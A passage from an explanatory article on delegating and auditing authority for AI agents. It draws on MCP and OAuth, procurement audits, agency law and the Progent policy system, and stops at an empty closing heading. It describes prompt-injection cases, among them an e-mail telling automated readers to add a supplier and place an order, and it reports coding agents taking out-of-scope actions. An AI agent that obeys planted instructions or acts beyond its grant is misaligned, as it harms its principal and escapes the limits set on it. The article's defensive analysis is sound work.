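# Recording and auditing the authority delegated to AI agents

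## What authority an AI agent has, and who gives it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing steps and carrying them out in other computer systems. It can read files, send messages, change records or spend money. Its authority to do this comes from its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Authority means the resources an agent may use and the effects it may bring about. People in computer security, company management and law have long faced the problem of how to delegate authority, limit it and take it back. Agents make this harder, largely because nobody knows beforehand which steps an agent will choose, and because people keep finding new uses for an agent that already works.

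In January, a hypothetical company that makes water pumps sets up a purchasing agent that can read a parts catalogue and place orders of up to $500 each at two suppliers. When a mechanic types that the workshop is short of seals, the agent looks up the part, compares the two suppliers' prices and orders a box.

### Tools, accounts and checks

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it place orders, the software around the model offers it tools, which are named operations with stated inputs. An order tool, for example, might take a part number, a quantity and a supplier. The model writes a call to the tool, and ordinary code executes it. That code needs an account with the supplier, or a token that the supplier's computers accept in place of a password. A rule should also check the call against what the company has allowed, such as whether it names one of the two suppliers and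 keeps the total within $500. The rule can sit in the software that runs the model, in the tool or at the supplier. If the rule is missing, nobody may notice, because the agent can order seals just as well without it.

Agents usually get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that dates from November 2024. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools. The agent's own software, the client, fetches the list, shows it to the model and passes on the model's calls. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

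*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she has to give the service her password, which lets it into her whole account. She can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locks out anyone else who uses it. With OAuth, she logs in at an authorization server and approves the request, and the server issues the printing service an access token with a limited scope and lifetime.

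Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adopts this arrangement, with the MCP server in the role of the photo site and the agent's client in the role of the printing service. But authorization is optional in MCP, and the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that many implementations leave out even authentication, the check of who is calling.

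The woman with the photos gives the agent its authority herself. In a company, the authority often comes from someone the agent's user has never met. Anthropic offers a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connection to an MCP server once, after which employees in the right groups have it from their first login. A company can also give the agent a service account, the kind of login used for payroll systems and nightly batch jobs. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock of the network company Cloudflare argues that this is a poor fit because such accounts often have broad scopes and long-lived keys, so the key for a ten-minute job still works long after the job is over.

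### What the company granted and what its systems let through

A permission is one rule that allows a stated operation on a stated resource, such as "read the parts catalogue" or "place orders of up to $500 at supplier A". A grant is a recorded act by which a principal gives an agent permissions under stated conditions. For example, the pump company's purchasing manager makes a grant by signing a page in January that lists the agent's permissions and their purpose, which is restocking the workshop.

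An approval is a yes, from a person or an automated checker, to a single action or a wider grant of authority. If the agent proposes buying a motor for $620 and the manager clicks "allow", she may be agreeing to that one purchase or to a new spending limit. The click looks the same either way, so unless the system records which she meant, anyone who reviews the approval later will have to guess.

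The most important distinction is between granted authority, which is what the principal's recorded grants allow the agent to bring about, and effective authority, which is everything the surrounding systems would let it bring about. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a research survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), shows how effective authority can exceed granted authority. A user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy file correctly records the content and the recipient. The system then issues the agent a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks only that the credential is genuine, so it would deliver any message to anyone, even though each component has followed its own rules.

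Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a relation between sets. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) the effects that those controls let through. Every effect in E(M(P)), once translated into the policy's terms, must be among the effects that P allows. The controls let through a mail to Bob, which P does not allow, so the implementation fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. Blocking mail that P permits would prevent useful work, but it would not give the agent extra authority.

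The NSA describes a gap of this kind in the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers keep code. Users gave the server's tools blanket access to act for them, so the tools could read and write in both private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private material into a public repository without the user's knowledge. The users may have granted all of this when they clicked through the consent screen. If so, the grant was far wider than the job required, and comparing it with the token would not reveal the problem.

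Being able to call a tool is a different matter again from being allowed to use it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may shorten its list to the tools that the caller's token covers, but it need not. An agent with a token for reading files can therefore see a tool for writing them, call it, and get back a refusal with the error "insufficient_scope" and the name of the scope it lacks. (The client should then ask for a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one together, which is one way for permissions to pile up.)

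Suppose the pump company's supplier shows every customer the same list of tools, including one that cancels orders. The January grant does not mention cancelling, so the agent is not allowed to use that tool, whether the supplier's system refuses the call or accepts it and cancels the order. Adding "never cancel an order" to the agent's instructions would probably help, but the agent could still call the tool. As Silverlock argues, instructions in a prompt influence what a model does without enforcing anything, and text that the model reads later can lead it to disregard them.

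### Least privilege and complete mediation

The standard principles for limiting authority are half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight of them in 1975, and two bear directly on agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were accordingly wary of programs that save time by remembering an earlier yes, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. (Their vocabulary differs on one point: a "principal" in their glossary is whatever entity receives authorizations, so the purchasing agent itself would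 count as one.)

To apply least privilege, someone has to know what the job requires. For a payroll program, an engineer can read the code and list the files it opens. An agent often picks its next step only after seeing the result of the last one, so no such list exists when permissions are granted. The permissions needed also depend on the agent's plan. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent that has to write a report from approved records. It could process the records on the company's own machines, or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses. In that case, a tool that trims permissions to fit that plan would remove nothing, even though the first plan does the same job with much less authority.

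Their remedy is to consider permissions when choosing a plan. Let A(π) be the set of permissions that plan π needs and G the set available under the current grant. Among the plans that are good enough, the agent should look for one where A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that G already contains everything the plan needs. It should ask for more permissions or settle for a smaller result only if no such plan exists. This is sensible, but it does not always yield an answer. One plan may need sensitive files inside the company while another needs to disclose less sensitive ones outside it, so neither clearly requires less authority. The agent may also need permissions to explore before it can tell what the plans are, and Zhou and Zhang suggest a separate, limited grant for this.

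In Silverlock, a person writes a template for each kind of task. The system fixes the agent's permissions from the template when the task starts and denies everything the template leaves out. For example, a grant might let one agent read three named tables for ten minutes. This looks clearly right for a job that recurs every night, but people also want agents for some jobs that nobody has done before, and it is less clear who could write the templates for those.

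Complete mediation is also difficult because one call by an agent can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services that a check on the first call does not cover. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp complain that systems commonly check authority when a session begins rather than at each action. An agent whose authority is withdrawn during a task carries on if its token is still valid, whereas a person who loses a job halfway through a task generally stops.

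### The confused deputy

A program can pass every permission check and still do something nobody authorized. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, at a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff let it write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

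The customer had no right to access that file, which the compiler could access for another purpose. The compiler got its authority from both the customer and the licence, and it could not indicate which source it was using at any moment. Hardy's most useful remark is that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when someone added the licence.

The purchasing agent goes the same way over its first year:

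| Month | What changes | Who agrees | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The agent can read the catalogue and order up to $500 at a time from two suppliers | Purchasing manager | Restocking small parts |
| April | The limit rises to $2,000 an order | Purchasing manager | Motors cost more than $500 |
| June | The agent can read and send e-mail from the purchasing mailbox | IT administrator | Chasing late deliveries |
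| September | The agent can add suppliers | Purchasing manager | One supplier has run out of seals |
| November | The agent can start a sub-agent that collects quotes | IT developer | Comparing prices takes too long |

All five decisions are reasonable. But in December a stranger sends the purchasing mailbox a message that offers cheap seals and tells any automated reader to register the sender as a supplier and order a trial batch. The stranger can't add suppliers or spend the company's money, but the agent can do both. In June the same message could not have won the stranger an order, because the agent could buy from only two firms. The September decision made reading e-mail more dangerous, although nobody was considering e-mail at the time.

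Hardy's solution was the capability, a key that both names a file and carries the right to use it. A customer could then have directed the compiler to the billing file only by giving it such a key, which the customer didn't have. Capabilities solve only part of the problem for agents. The compiler's code fixed in advance what each file was for, but an agent's model receives its instructions and a stranger's e-mail as one stream of text and decides what to do based on both. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose that the system track what each source may decide. For example, a trusted directory may determine which address is Alice's. If a document contains a request to send a copy to Bob, sending it requires new authority from someone entitled to grant it.

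### Who it was, what it did, what it was allowed to do

Suppose the trial batch arrives with a bill for $1,900, and the purchasing manager wants to know what happened. The login records show that the purchasing agent used its own account. The activity log shows that it read a message at 10:02, added a supplier at 10:03 and placed an order at 10:04. She can now tell who acted and what it did, but not whether it was allowed to. For that she needs the grants in force that day and their conditions, including whether the September permission covered any supplier or only firms that someone in the department had vetted.

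People often take one of these records for another. A successful login looks like proof of authority, though it establishes only identity. Bucci and colleagues add that even when an organisation keeps both authorizations and actions on file, nothing may tie a given action to the grant behind it. They cite a system that signed the permission and the request as two separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions, and the cure was a single signature over both. (How to prove on whose behalf an agent acted, when one agent has passed the work to another, is a larger problem.)

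The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no log or record only minimal operating data. Silverlock recommends that each entry name the task, the principal, the agent that acted, the operation and the result of the policy check. It also recommends that the entries come from the systems that enforce the rules, since whoever can manipulate a model's actions can also manipulate its account of them. Even in such a log, an entry marked "allowed" at 10:04 shows only that some system let the order through, which is evidence of the agent's effective authority. Whether the company had granted that authority depends on what the manager wrote down in September.

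## How firms, public bodies and the law handle delegated authority

The purchasing manager could give the agent only authority that the company had first given her. Companies usually settle this in a delegation-of-authority schedule, a table in which each row is a kind of decision, each column is a post, and each cell holds the most that the person in that post may decide alone. The pump company's might look like this:

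| Decision | Workshop supervisor | Purchasing manager | Finance director | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order parts from a listed supplier | Up to $500 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 | Any amount |
| Add a supplier to the list | May propose | May propose | Decides | – |
| Sign a contract for more than a year | No | No | Up to $50,000 | Any amount |
| Change this schedule | No | No | May propose | Decides |

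The notes under such a table matter as much as the figures. They might apply each limit to the whole purchase, even if it is split across several invoices. A manager who goes on leave may pass her authority to a deputy in writing, up to her own limit and until a stated date, but the deputy may not pass it on. Authority goes with the post, so a purchasing manager who moves to sales loses hers the day she moves. The company reissues the schedule whenever it creates or abolishes a post.

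Under this schedule, the purchasing manager had the authority to raise the agent's limit to $2,000 in April, but not to let it add suppliers in September, because she wasn't allowed to add them herself. To find that mistake, someone has to compare the grant with the authority of the person who made it, because the agent's list of permissions doesn't show what that person was allowed to grant.

### Warrants and ratification

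The US government is unusually strict about recording this kind of authority. Apart from small purchases, only contracting officers may commit it to a contract. Each holds a warrant, a certificate that appoints the officer and states any limits beyond those already in law. Section 1.602 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, requires that officers receive clear written instructions about their limits and that the public be able to find out what those limits are.

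Other staff can buy small things with a purchase card, a credit card whose bill goes to the government agency. The limit for these "micro-purchases" rose from $2,500 in 1994 to $10,000 in 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019), spending on the cards grew from $527 million in 1993 to $19.5 billion in 2011, and the cards save an estimated $1.7 billion a year in administrative costs. Those savings help explain why the government has kept the cards despite a long series of critical audits.

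When a government employee agrees to a purchase without authority, the agreement is an unauthorized commitment and does not bind the government. An official who has the authority may ratify it, meaning approve it after the event. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments* sets the conditions. The government must have accepted the goods or stand to benefit from them, and the contract must be one that a contracting officer could properly have made. A contracting officer must find the price fair and recommend payment, usually with a lawyer's agreement. The money must have been available on the day of the commitment and still be available at ratification. Agencies may not use the procedure in a way that encourages more unauthorized commitments.

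Ratifying a purchase covers only that purchase and does not change the employee's limit, so it is not ambiguous in the way the manager's click on the $620 motor is.

If nobody ratifies an unauthorized commitment, the supplier may go unpaid. Under the Department of Education Acquisition Regulation, even a contracting officer cannot bind the government beyond the limits of their warrant, and employees who make such commitments face discipline.

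At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, staff broke these rules on a large scale. The VA Office of Inspector General (2015) told Congress that cardholders had made about 15,600 potential unauthorized commitments in two years, worth about $85.6 million, and that the department had broken the law by not putting the ones it knew of through ratification. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of VHA's Purchase Card Use To Procure Prosthetics* (2017) estimated that 53,400 of 87,100 card purchases of prosthetics in fiscal year 2015 (61%), worth about $520.7 million, were improper and unauthorized.

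The auditors blamed controls that did not restrict these purchases to staff with the authority to make them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found the same weakness a decade earlier. GAO's *VHA Purchase Cards*, a 2004 audit of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the VA's hospital arm, found that buyers lacked the necessary warrant for 19 of 76 sampled purchases above $2,500. The payments still went through because the cards worked whether or not their holders had warrants, so these employees' effective authority exceeded their granted authority.

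Ratification needs its own delegation schedule. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Acquisition Regulation, a senior executive decides cases of $25,000 and above, and the chief of a contracting office decides smaller ones. The chief may not re-delegate this power or approve a case for which they prepared the findings as contracting officer. USDA, the US agriculture department, kept dated notes of changes to a similar delegation, which removed one post in February 1999 and added another in December 2001. The dates let a reader work out who held the power on any given day.

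### Segregation of duties

The EPA's bar on approving one's own case applies segregation of duties, the principle that no one person should control every important step of a transaction. In purchasing, one employee might approve an order, another place it, and another sign for the delivery. Someone who both orders and receives laptops can steal one. A spending limit would reduce how much that person could steal, while requiring a second person's signature would mean they needed an accomplice.

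Auditors of financial controls routinely look for this separation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US listed companies to report each year on their controls over financial reporting, and giving one person incompatible duties can count as a "material weakness", the most serious kind of finding. In purchase-card audits, GAO samples transactions and asks for a receipt or packing slip signed and dated by someone other than the cardholder. In its 2002 audit *Navy Is Vulnerable to Fraud and Abuse*, GAO estimated that 58 to 67% of transactions at the Navy and Marine Corps units it tested had no such document. GAO later estimated that nearly 41% of card transactions across the government between July 2005 and June 2006 lacked proof of proper authorization, independent receipt, or both.

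The Navy's auditors required ticks or notes on the monthly statement as well as the approving official's signature, because someone had to certify each bill before the Navy could pay it and would probably do so whether or not anyone had read it. Between 80 and 98% of transactions failed this test.

These figures measure missing evidence, and most of the goods presumably arrived. In 2017, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* reported little sign of improper or potentially fraudulent small purchases, although the paperwork was still incomplete. Most employees don't steal even when weak separation of duties gives them the chance.

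Small offices also have trouble finding enough staff. At VHA, 15 of the 180 coordinators who monitored card use held cards themselves, and made 9,411 purchases worth $5.5 million in a year. All but one of those accounts had closed by the end of the audit. The exception stayed open under a written request from 1997, on the grounds that the office had no other staff for the job.

By September the purchasing agent can both add suppliers and order from them. Auditors treat this as a standard example of conflicting duties, because a person with both powers can invent a supplier and send it money. Each permission looks harmless in its own row of the schedule, so somebody has to check the permissions in combination.

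### Split purchases and accounts left open

A cardholder who wants to spend $4,950 on a $2,500 limit can ask the seller to charge the card twice. Federal rules forbid such split purchases, but each charge passes an automatic check on its own. A VHA cardholder did this to pay for 110 hotel rooms for patients who lived far from the hospital, with charges of $2,500 and $2,450. She noted in the file that the previous administrator of the card programme had told her to. At Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base, someone bought about $17,000 of combat boots in eight transactions in one day.

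To find splits, GAO searched VHA's records for cardholders who had paid the same seller more than once in a day and whose combined payments exceeded their limit. The search found 63,502 transactions worth $89.4 million. The auditors examined a sample of 280, confirmed 49 as splits, and estimated from the sample that split purchases totaled $17.1 million for the year (95% confidence interval: $12.4 million to $21.9 million). Most of the transactions the search found were therefore innocent, or at least not proven to be splits. FEDweek reported a later count of some 226,000 potential splits worth over $560 million in the VA's 2019 data. That count also came from matching records, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

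People still split purchases to stay under approval limits. The Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) found several instances. Some people do it to save themselves trouble and others to steal. A VA official in New Jersey paid about $3.4 million to a friend's companies, keeping each payment just under the $25,000 that would have required further approval, according to *VA Spent $5 billion-plus on Improper Medical Supply Purchases* (2015).

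A buyer who splits a purchase exceeds their authority even if every part is within the limit. At one VA health care system, the VA Office of Inspector General treated 178 split purchases, worth $425,000, as unauthorized commitments and recommended that the director seek ratification. An AI agent with a limit of $500 an order could produce the same pattern just by reordering whenever stock runs low, so it also needs a cumulative limit.

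Spending limits can also be too high to restrain spending. VHA's cardholders had combined monthly credit limits of $1.2 billion but spent about $112 million a month. Five of them had monthly limits of about $10 million each and spent an average of $111,310.

Cards can also stay active after their holders leave. VHA had 18 accounts that stayed open after the cardholders had left and their last purchases had been settled, one of them for 339 days. GAO found in 2002 that an Army cardholder at Fort Benning had charged $30,000 of personal goods and cash advances in 178 transactions, some of them after retiring. The official who certified the bills did not notice the purchases or the retirement.

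### The Kerviel case

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had cost it €4.9 billion through unauthorized bets on share indices. He had worked in the bank's middle office, which processes and checks trades, from 2000 to 2005. The bank at first alleged that he had misappropriated computer access codes, according to Money Management. In a popular version of the story, he used log-ins left over from his old job.

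The bank's own inquiry does not support this. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) states that investigators could not prove any of seven suspected cases of improper access, because the bank's first task force had misread the evidence. The final report, Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), found no sign that he had used anyone's log-in without that person's knowledge.

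He did use a function that the bank meant only for trading assistants but that its software left open to traders. It let him correct the recorded value of his positions, and he made at least nine false corrections to hide his profits. He also still knew the bank's control procedures from his time in the middle office, and he exploited that knowledge, according to the bank's first account in *Back-office savvy aided SG fraud*. He entered 947 fictitious trades that seemed to cancel the risk of his real ones, chose types that nobody would confirm for days or weeks, and deleted them before anyone did. The bank checked the value corrections only at the end of each month, so he removed those before the checks. Closing his old accounts, if there were any, would not have prevented any of this.

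Kerviel's managers had also let him trade outside his assignment. From 2004 his first manager tolerated bets on the day's price movements, and the inquiry found no formal record of the limits on these bets. When that manager left in January 2007, nobody took over for two and a half months. In March Kerviel himself validated the earnings of his main trading account. By the end of that month he had a hidden position of about €5.5 billion.

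The bank had an interest in claiming that it had been deceived. According to Mediapart, Kerviel maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing, and they denied it. In 2016 a French appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings.

### Authority that no document records

When a manager tolerates something for long enough, the law may treat it as permitted. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, sets out the rules for a representative who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Express authority comes from the principal's words, such as "order up to $500 of parts". Implied authority covers what the representative reasonably believes the principal wants beyond those words, including the steps the job requires. For example, a buyer who is allowed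 to order parts can presumably also arrange their delivery. Express and implied authority together make up actual authority.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an employee who has no actual authority can still bind a company if the other party reasonably believes the employee has it and that belief comes from something the company said or did. Giving someone the title "purchasing manager" may be enough for ordinary purchases.

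In the English case *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1967), the chairman of a company ran it as if he were its managing director, although the board had never appointed him to that post. He regularly committed the company to contracts and told the board afterwards, and the directors acquiesced. The Court of Appeal held that he had actual authority to sign the guarantees in dispute, because the board had given it to him by its conduct.

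The same could happen at the pump company with a human buyer whose limit is $500. If the manager sees and pays his $800 orders for a year without objecting, he can reasonably conclude that she wants him to place them. The schedule still lists his limit as $500, but his actual authority has probably grown. An auditor who relies on recorded grants would then underestimate what the company has allowed.

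This argument is weaker for someone who hides what he does. Société Générale argues that Kerviel's fictitious trades and forgeries indicate that he knew the bank would not permit his positions. Under the Restatement's test, the bank's tolerance of small, visible bets might have given him authority to make more of them, but it could hardly have covered the €30 billion in positions that he concealed.

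Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Suppose the purchasing manager leaves, and nobody tells a supplier who has taken her orders for years. If she then orders more motors in the company's name, the company may have to pay for them. Her apparent authority ends only when the supplier can no longer reasonably believe she has authority, so the company should tell its suppliers as well as close her account. The federal government is better protected, because the US Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its official lacks authority.

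### Applying agency law to AI agents

According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly all US states have adopted, programs acting for two parties can still form a contract, even if no person has reviewed the terms.

The best-known rulings reach similar results on other legal grounds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong advice about bereavement fares from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to decide what authority a chatbot can have. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held a cryptocurrency exchange to trades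 that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known to decide whether there had been a mistake, because the program could do only what its code fixed in advance. That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because its developer may not know what it will order.

Whichever approach a court takes, a spending limit that the supplier cannot see probably gives the pump company little protection. Suppose the agent orders $3,000 of seals against an internal limit of $2,000. If the court treats the agent as an instrument, the order is the company's own. If it borrows the rules on apparent authority, the supplier will point to a year of orders that the company paid for.

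Scholars have concentrated on other questions. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may operate a person's account on a platform such as a shop or a social network. They hold that the agent's authority comes from the account holder, who can revoke it and cannot authorize anything she may not do herself. They argue that users and developers invest too little in agents if the platform may refuse them all, and that developers have too little reason to prevent harm to others if users alone decide. They therefore propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and allowing platforms to refuse the rest. The standard would include explicit authorization, revocability and auditability. They support this proposal with a theoretical model and illustrative simulations. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), is more doubtful about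 applying methods designed for human agents to AI, and argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on systems whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a different reason to doubt that a schedule tells the whole story. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model has a boss with the formal right to choose a project and a subordinate who can propose one. The boss finds out enough to pick her own favourite with probability E, and the subordinate finds out enough to pick his with probability e. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because their interests partly coincide and a blind choice could be disastrous. He therefore makes the decision with probability

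(1 − E)e.

If a manager studies one proposal in ten and her subordinate is informed nine times in ten, the subordinate decides 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) despite having no formal authority.

One Navy official had to review the statements of nearly 400 cardholders and regularly certified more than $1 million of spending a month. The official's chance of knowing whether any given purchase was sound must have been close to zero, so the cardholders had most of the real authority. A person who approves an AI agent's requests out of habit is in much the same position as that official.

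The model also contains an argument against close supervision. Let b be the subordinate's gain from his favourite project, βb his expected gain from hers, and g(e) the cost of his effort. His expected payoff is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e).

Each unit increase in e is worth (1 − E)b to the subordinate, so the more often his boss overrules him, the less reason he has to look for good projects. She may therefore do better to intervene less, or even to give up her formal authority. This half of the model probably doesn't apply to AI agents. As far as anyone knows, they don't search less thoroughly because a person might reject the result, so a company need not worry that checking an agent more closely will discourage it. The formula (1 − E)e applies to AI agents unchanged.

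### What carries over and what does not

A company can include an AI agent in its delegation schedule much as it would a junior employee. It can write down the agent's limit, check that whoever sets the limit has the authority to set it, keep incompatible duties apart, and have someone ratify an unauthorized order without raising the limit. The agent is easier to manage in one respect, because the company can erase its stored notes when its job changes, whereas Société Générale could not erase what Kerviel had learned in the middle office.

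Copying is harder to deal with, because a schedule is written for one purchasing manager and a developer can quickly start twenty copies of the purchasing agent. If the agent has a limit of $2,000 an order, the company has to decide whether that limit applies to each copy or to all of them combined. Copies also weaken segregation of duties, which works because a second person has separate interests and may notice what the first one missed. If one copy places orders and another approves them, an e-mail that misleads the first may well mislead the second.

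Reviewing purchases afterwards is less effective when an agent buys quickly. The Veterans Health Administration gave cardholders 17 days to match nearly all of their charges to their purchases, and approving officials another 14 days to certify them. That delay is tolerable for someone who buys a few things a week, but an agent that placed one order a minute could place 44,640 in those 31 days. A company using such an agent would have to check the spending limit before each order goes out, or at least stop the agent when its spending looks unusual.

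People also stay within their limits partly because they have something to lose. An Army cardholder who stole $30,000 went to prison for 18 months. But punishment is not certain. When GAO asked about the Navy cardholders whose improper or wasteful purchases it had described, one had lost the use of the card and none had been disciplined. An AI agent has no salary, career or savings to lose, and it cannot repay a supplier. The payment system therefore has to enforce limits on an agent that an employee might respect on paper. Losses will fall on the agent's principal or on someone the principal dealt with, so the company needs to name a person who answers for each agent before giving it money to spend.

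## What a written grant to an agent should say

The purchasing manager's page from January lists the agent's permissions and their purpose. It leaves out most of what she needed in December, such as which firms the agent could add as suppliers and who had to agree. She may well have had a rule in mind, but the agent could not follow it because nobody had written it down.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests of three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) on system-administration tasks and on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. Of 143 actions that went beyond the user's authorization, 132 broke rules that did not appear in the user's request or in any tool output. When the researchers reran the complete tasks with the rules spelled out, none of the agents proposed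 an out-of-scope action. But an agent that obeys written rules may still be able to break them, so a grant needs enforcement as well as clear wording.

### The fields of a grant

A grant should name the principal and the person who signs on the principal's behalf. Otherwise nobody can check whether that person was entitled to sign, which is how September's mistake went unnoticed. It should also name an owner who answers for the agent and can stop it. Without one, an agent can keep running after everyone who wanted it has left the company. The agent also needs its own identity. Microsoft recommends this in its security guidance and warns that when several agents share a secret key, nobody can hold any one of them accountable, and withdrawing access becomes slow and incomplete.

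Purpose is the hardest field to enforce, because no simple program can tell whether a box of seals counts as restocking the workshop. The field mainly helps the people who review the grant. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role for a read-only job. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and gives it more access than intended. A written purpose would at least show reviewers that the agent now has a second job.

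A grant should list the resources an agent may use as well as the actions it may take. Permission to "place orders", for example, means little until the grant names the suppliers. The grant can also limit the arguments of each call, such as the part, the recipient or the price. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent may call but do not authorize each call with its arguments. A general limit also does not replace the instructions for a task. As Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth*, a cap of $500 does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user has told it to pay $100.

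A grant should state the conditions that must hold when the agent acts, for example that stock of a part has run low. Without them, an agent can stay within its price limit and still buy seals that the workshop doesn't need. A grant also needs an end date because, as Microsoft notes, temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice. It becomes a standing permission, which remains usable after the task it was given for.

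A grant should say what a sub-agent may do. Otherwise a developer has to decide, and the easiest choice is to give the sub-agent the parent agent's account, including its power to spend. The grant should also list which actions need approval, who approves them and what each approval covers, so that approval to buy one motor can't be mistaken for a new spending limit. It should have a version number so that someone who reads the log later can find the text that was in force when the agent acted.

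After the trouble with the trial batch, the pump company might replace its five separate decisions with one grant:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 6, replacing version 5 of November |
| Principal | The pump company, through its purchasing manager, who may order up to $10,000 from listed suppliers |
| Accountable owner | The purchasing manager, or her deputy when she is on leave |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, in one running copy, under an account that nothing else uses |
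| Purpose | To keep the workshop stocked with small parts and motors at a fair price, which need not be the lowest on the market |
| Operations | Read the catalogue and stock list; place orders; read and answer e-mail; propose new suppliers |
| Resources | The parts catalogue, the stock list, suppliers A and B, the purchasing mailbox |
| Argument limits | Orders of up to $2,000 including delivery, for parts in the catalogue, delivered to the workshop; e-mail only to the addresses on file for A and B |
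| Conditions | Stock of the part is below its reorder level, or a mechanic has asked for it |
| Start and end | 10 January to 30 June |
| Sub-delegation | One sub-agent at a time, which may only read the catalogue and the two suppliers' prices, and which stops when it has delivered its quotes |
| Approval | The purchasing manager approves each order above $1,000. The finance director decides on each new supplier, and the agent may buy there only under a new version of this grant. Each yes covers one order or one supplier |

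Under this grant, the stranger's message could lead the agent to propose a supplier, and the finance director would see the proposal. If the company's systems enforce the grant's limits, the message could not lead the agent to order from the stranger.

A message from supplier A that recommends doubling the stock of seals is a harder case, because the order would satisfy every argument limit and violate only the condition about stock. The checking program has to read the stock list itself to enforce that condition, since an agent that has read a misleading message may misreport the stock.

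### Checking rules at every tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a system that enforces limits on the arguments of an agent's tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments, such as "allow orders when the supplier is A or B and the total is at most $2,000". Before each call, ordinary code finds the rules for that tool and applies the forbidding ones first. It blocks any call that no rule allows and sends the agent an error message with the reason.

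People can write these rules by hand, which is practical for limits that hold in every task. Writing a new set for each task would take too long, so Progent can have a language model draft the rules from the user's request and revise them as the work goes on. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has e-mailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting messages. If one of the e-mails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, the model might propose allowing that too.

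To catch this, Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let C(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

C(P′) ⊆ C(P),

and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes nine permissions and adds one. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, makes the comparison. An attacker who fools the model can therefore get it to propose a wider policy, but the policy doesn't take effect until a person or a preset rule approves it.

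Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agents remained about as useful. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and to zero with handwritten rules. These tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and assumed a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

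Progent assumes that the user's own request is honest and that every harmful effect requires a tool call. It can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. For example, a supplier could write a product description that persuades the purchasing agent to prefer its seals, and no rule would block it.

### Deriving permissions from a plan

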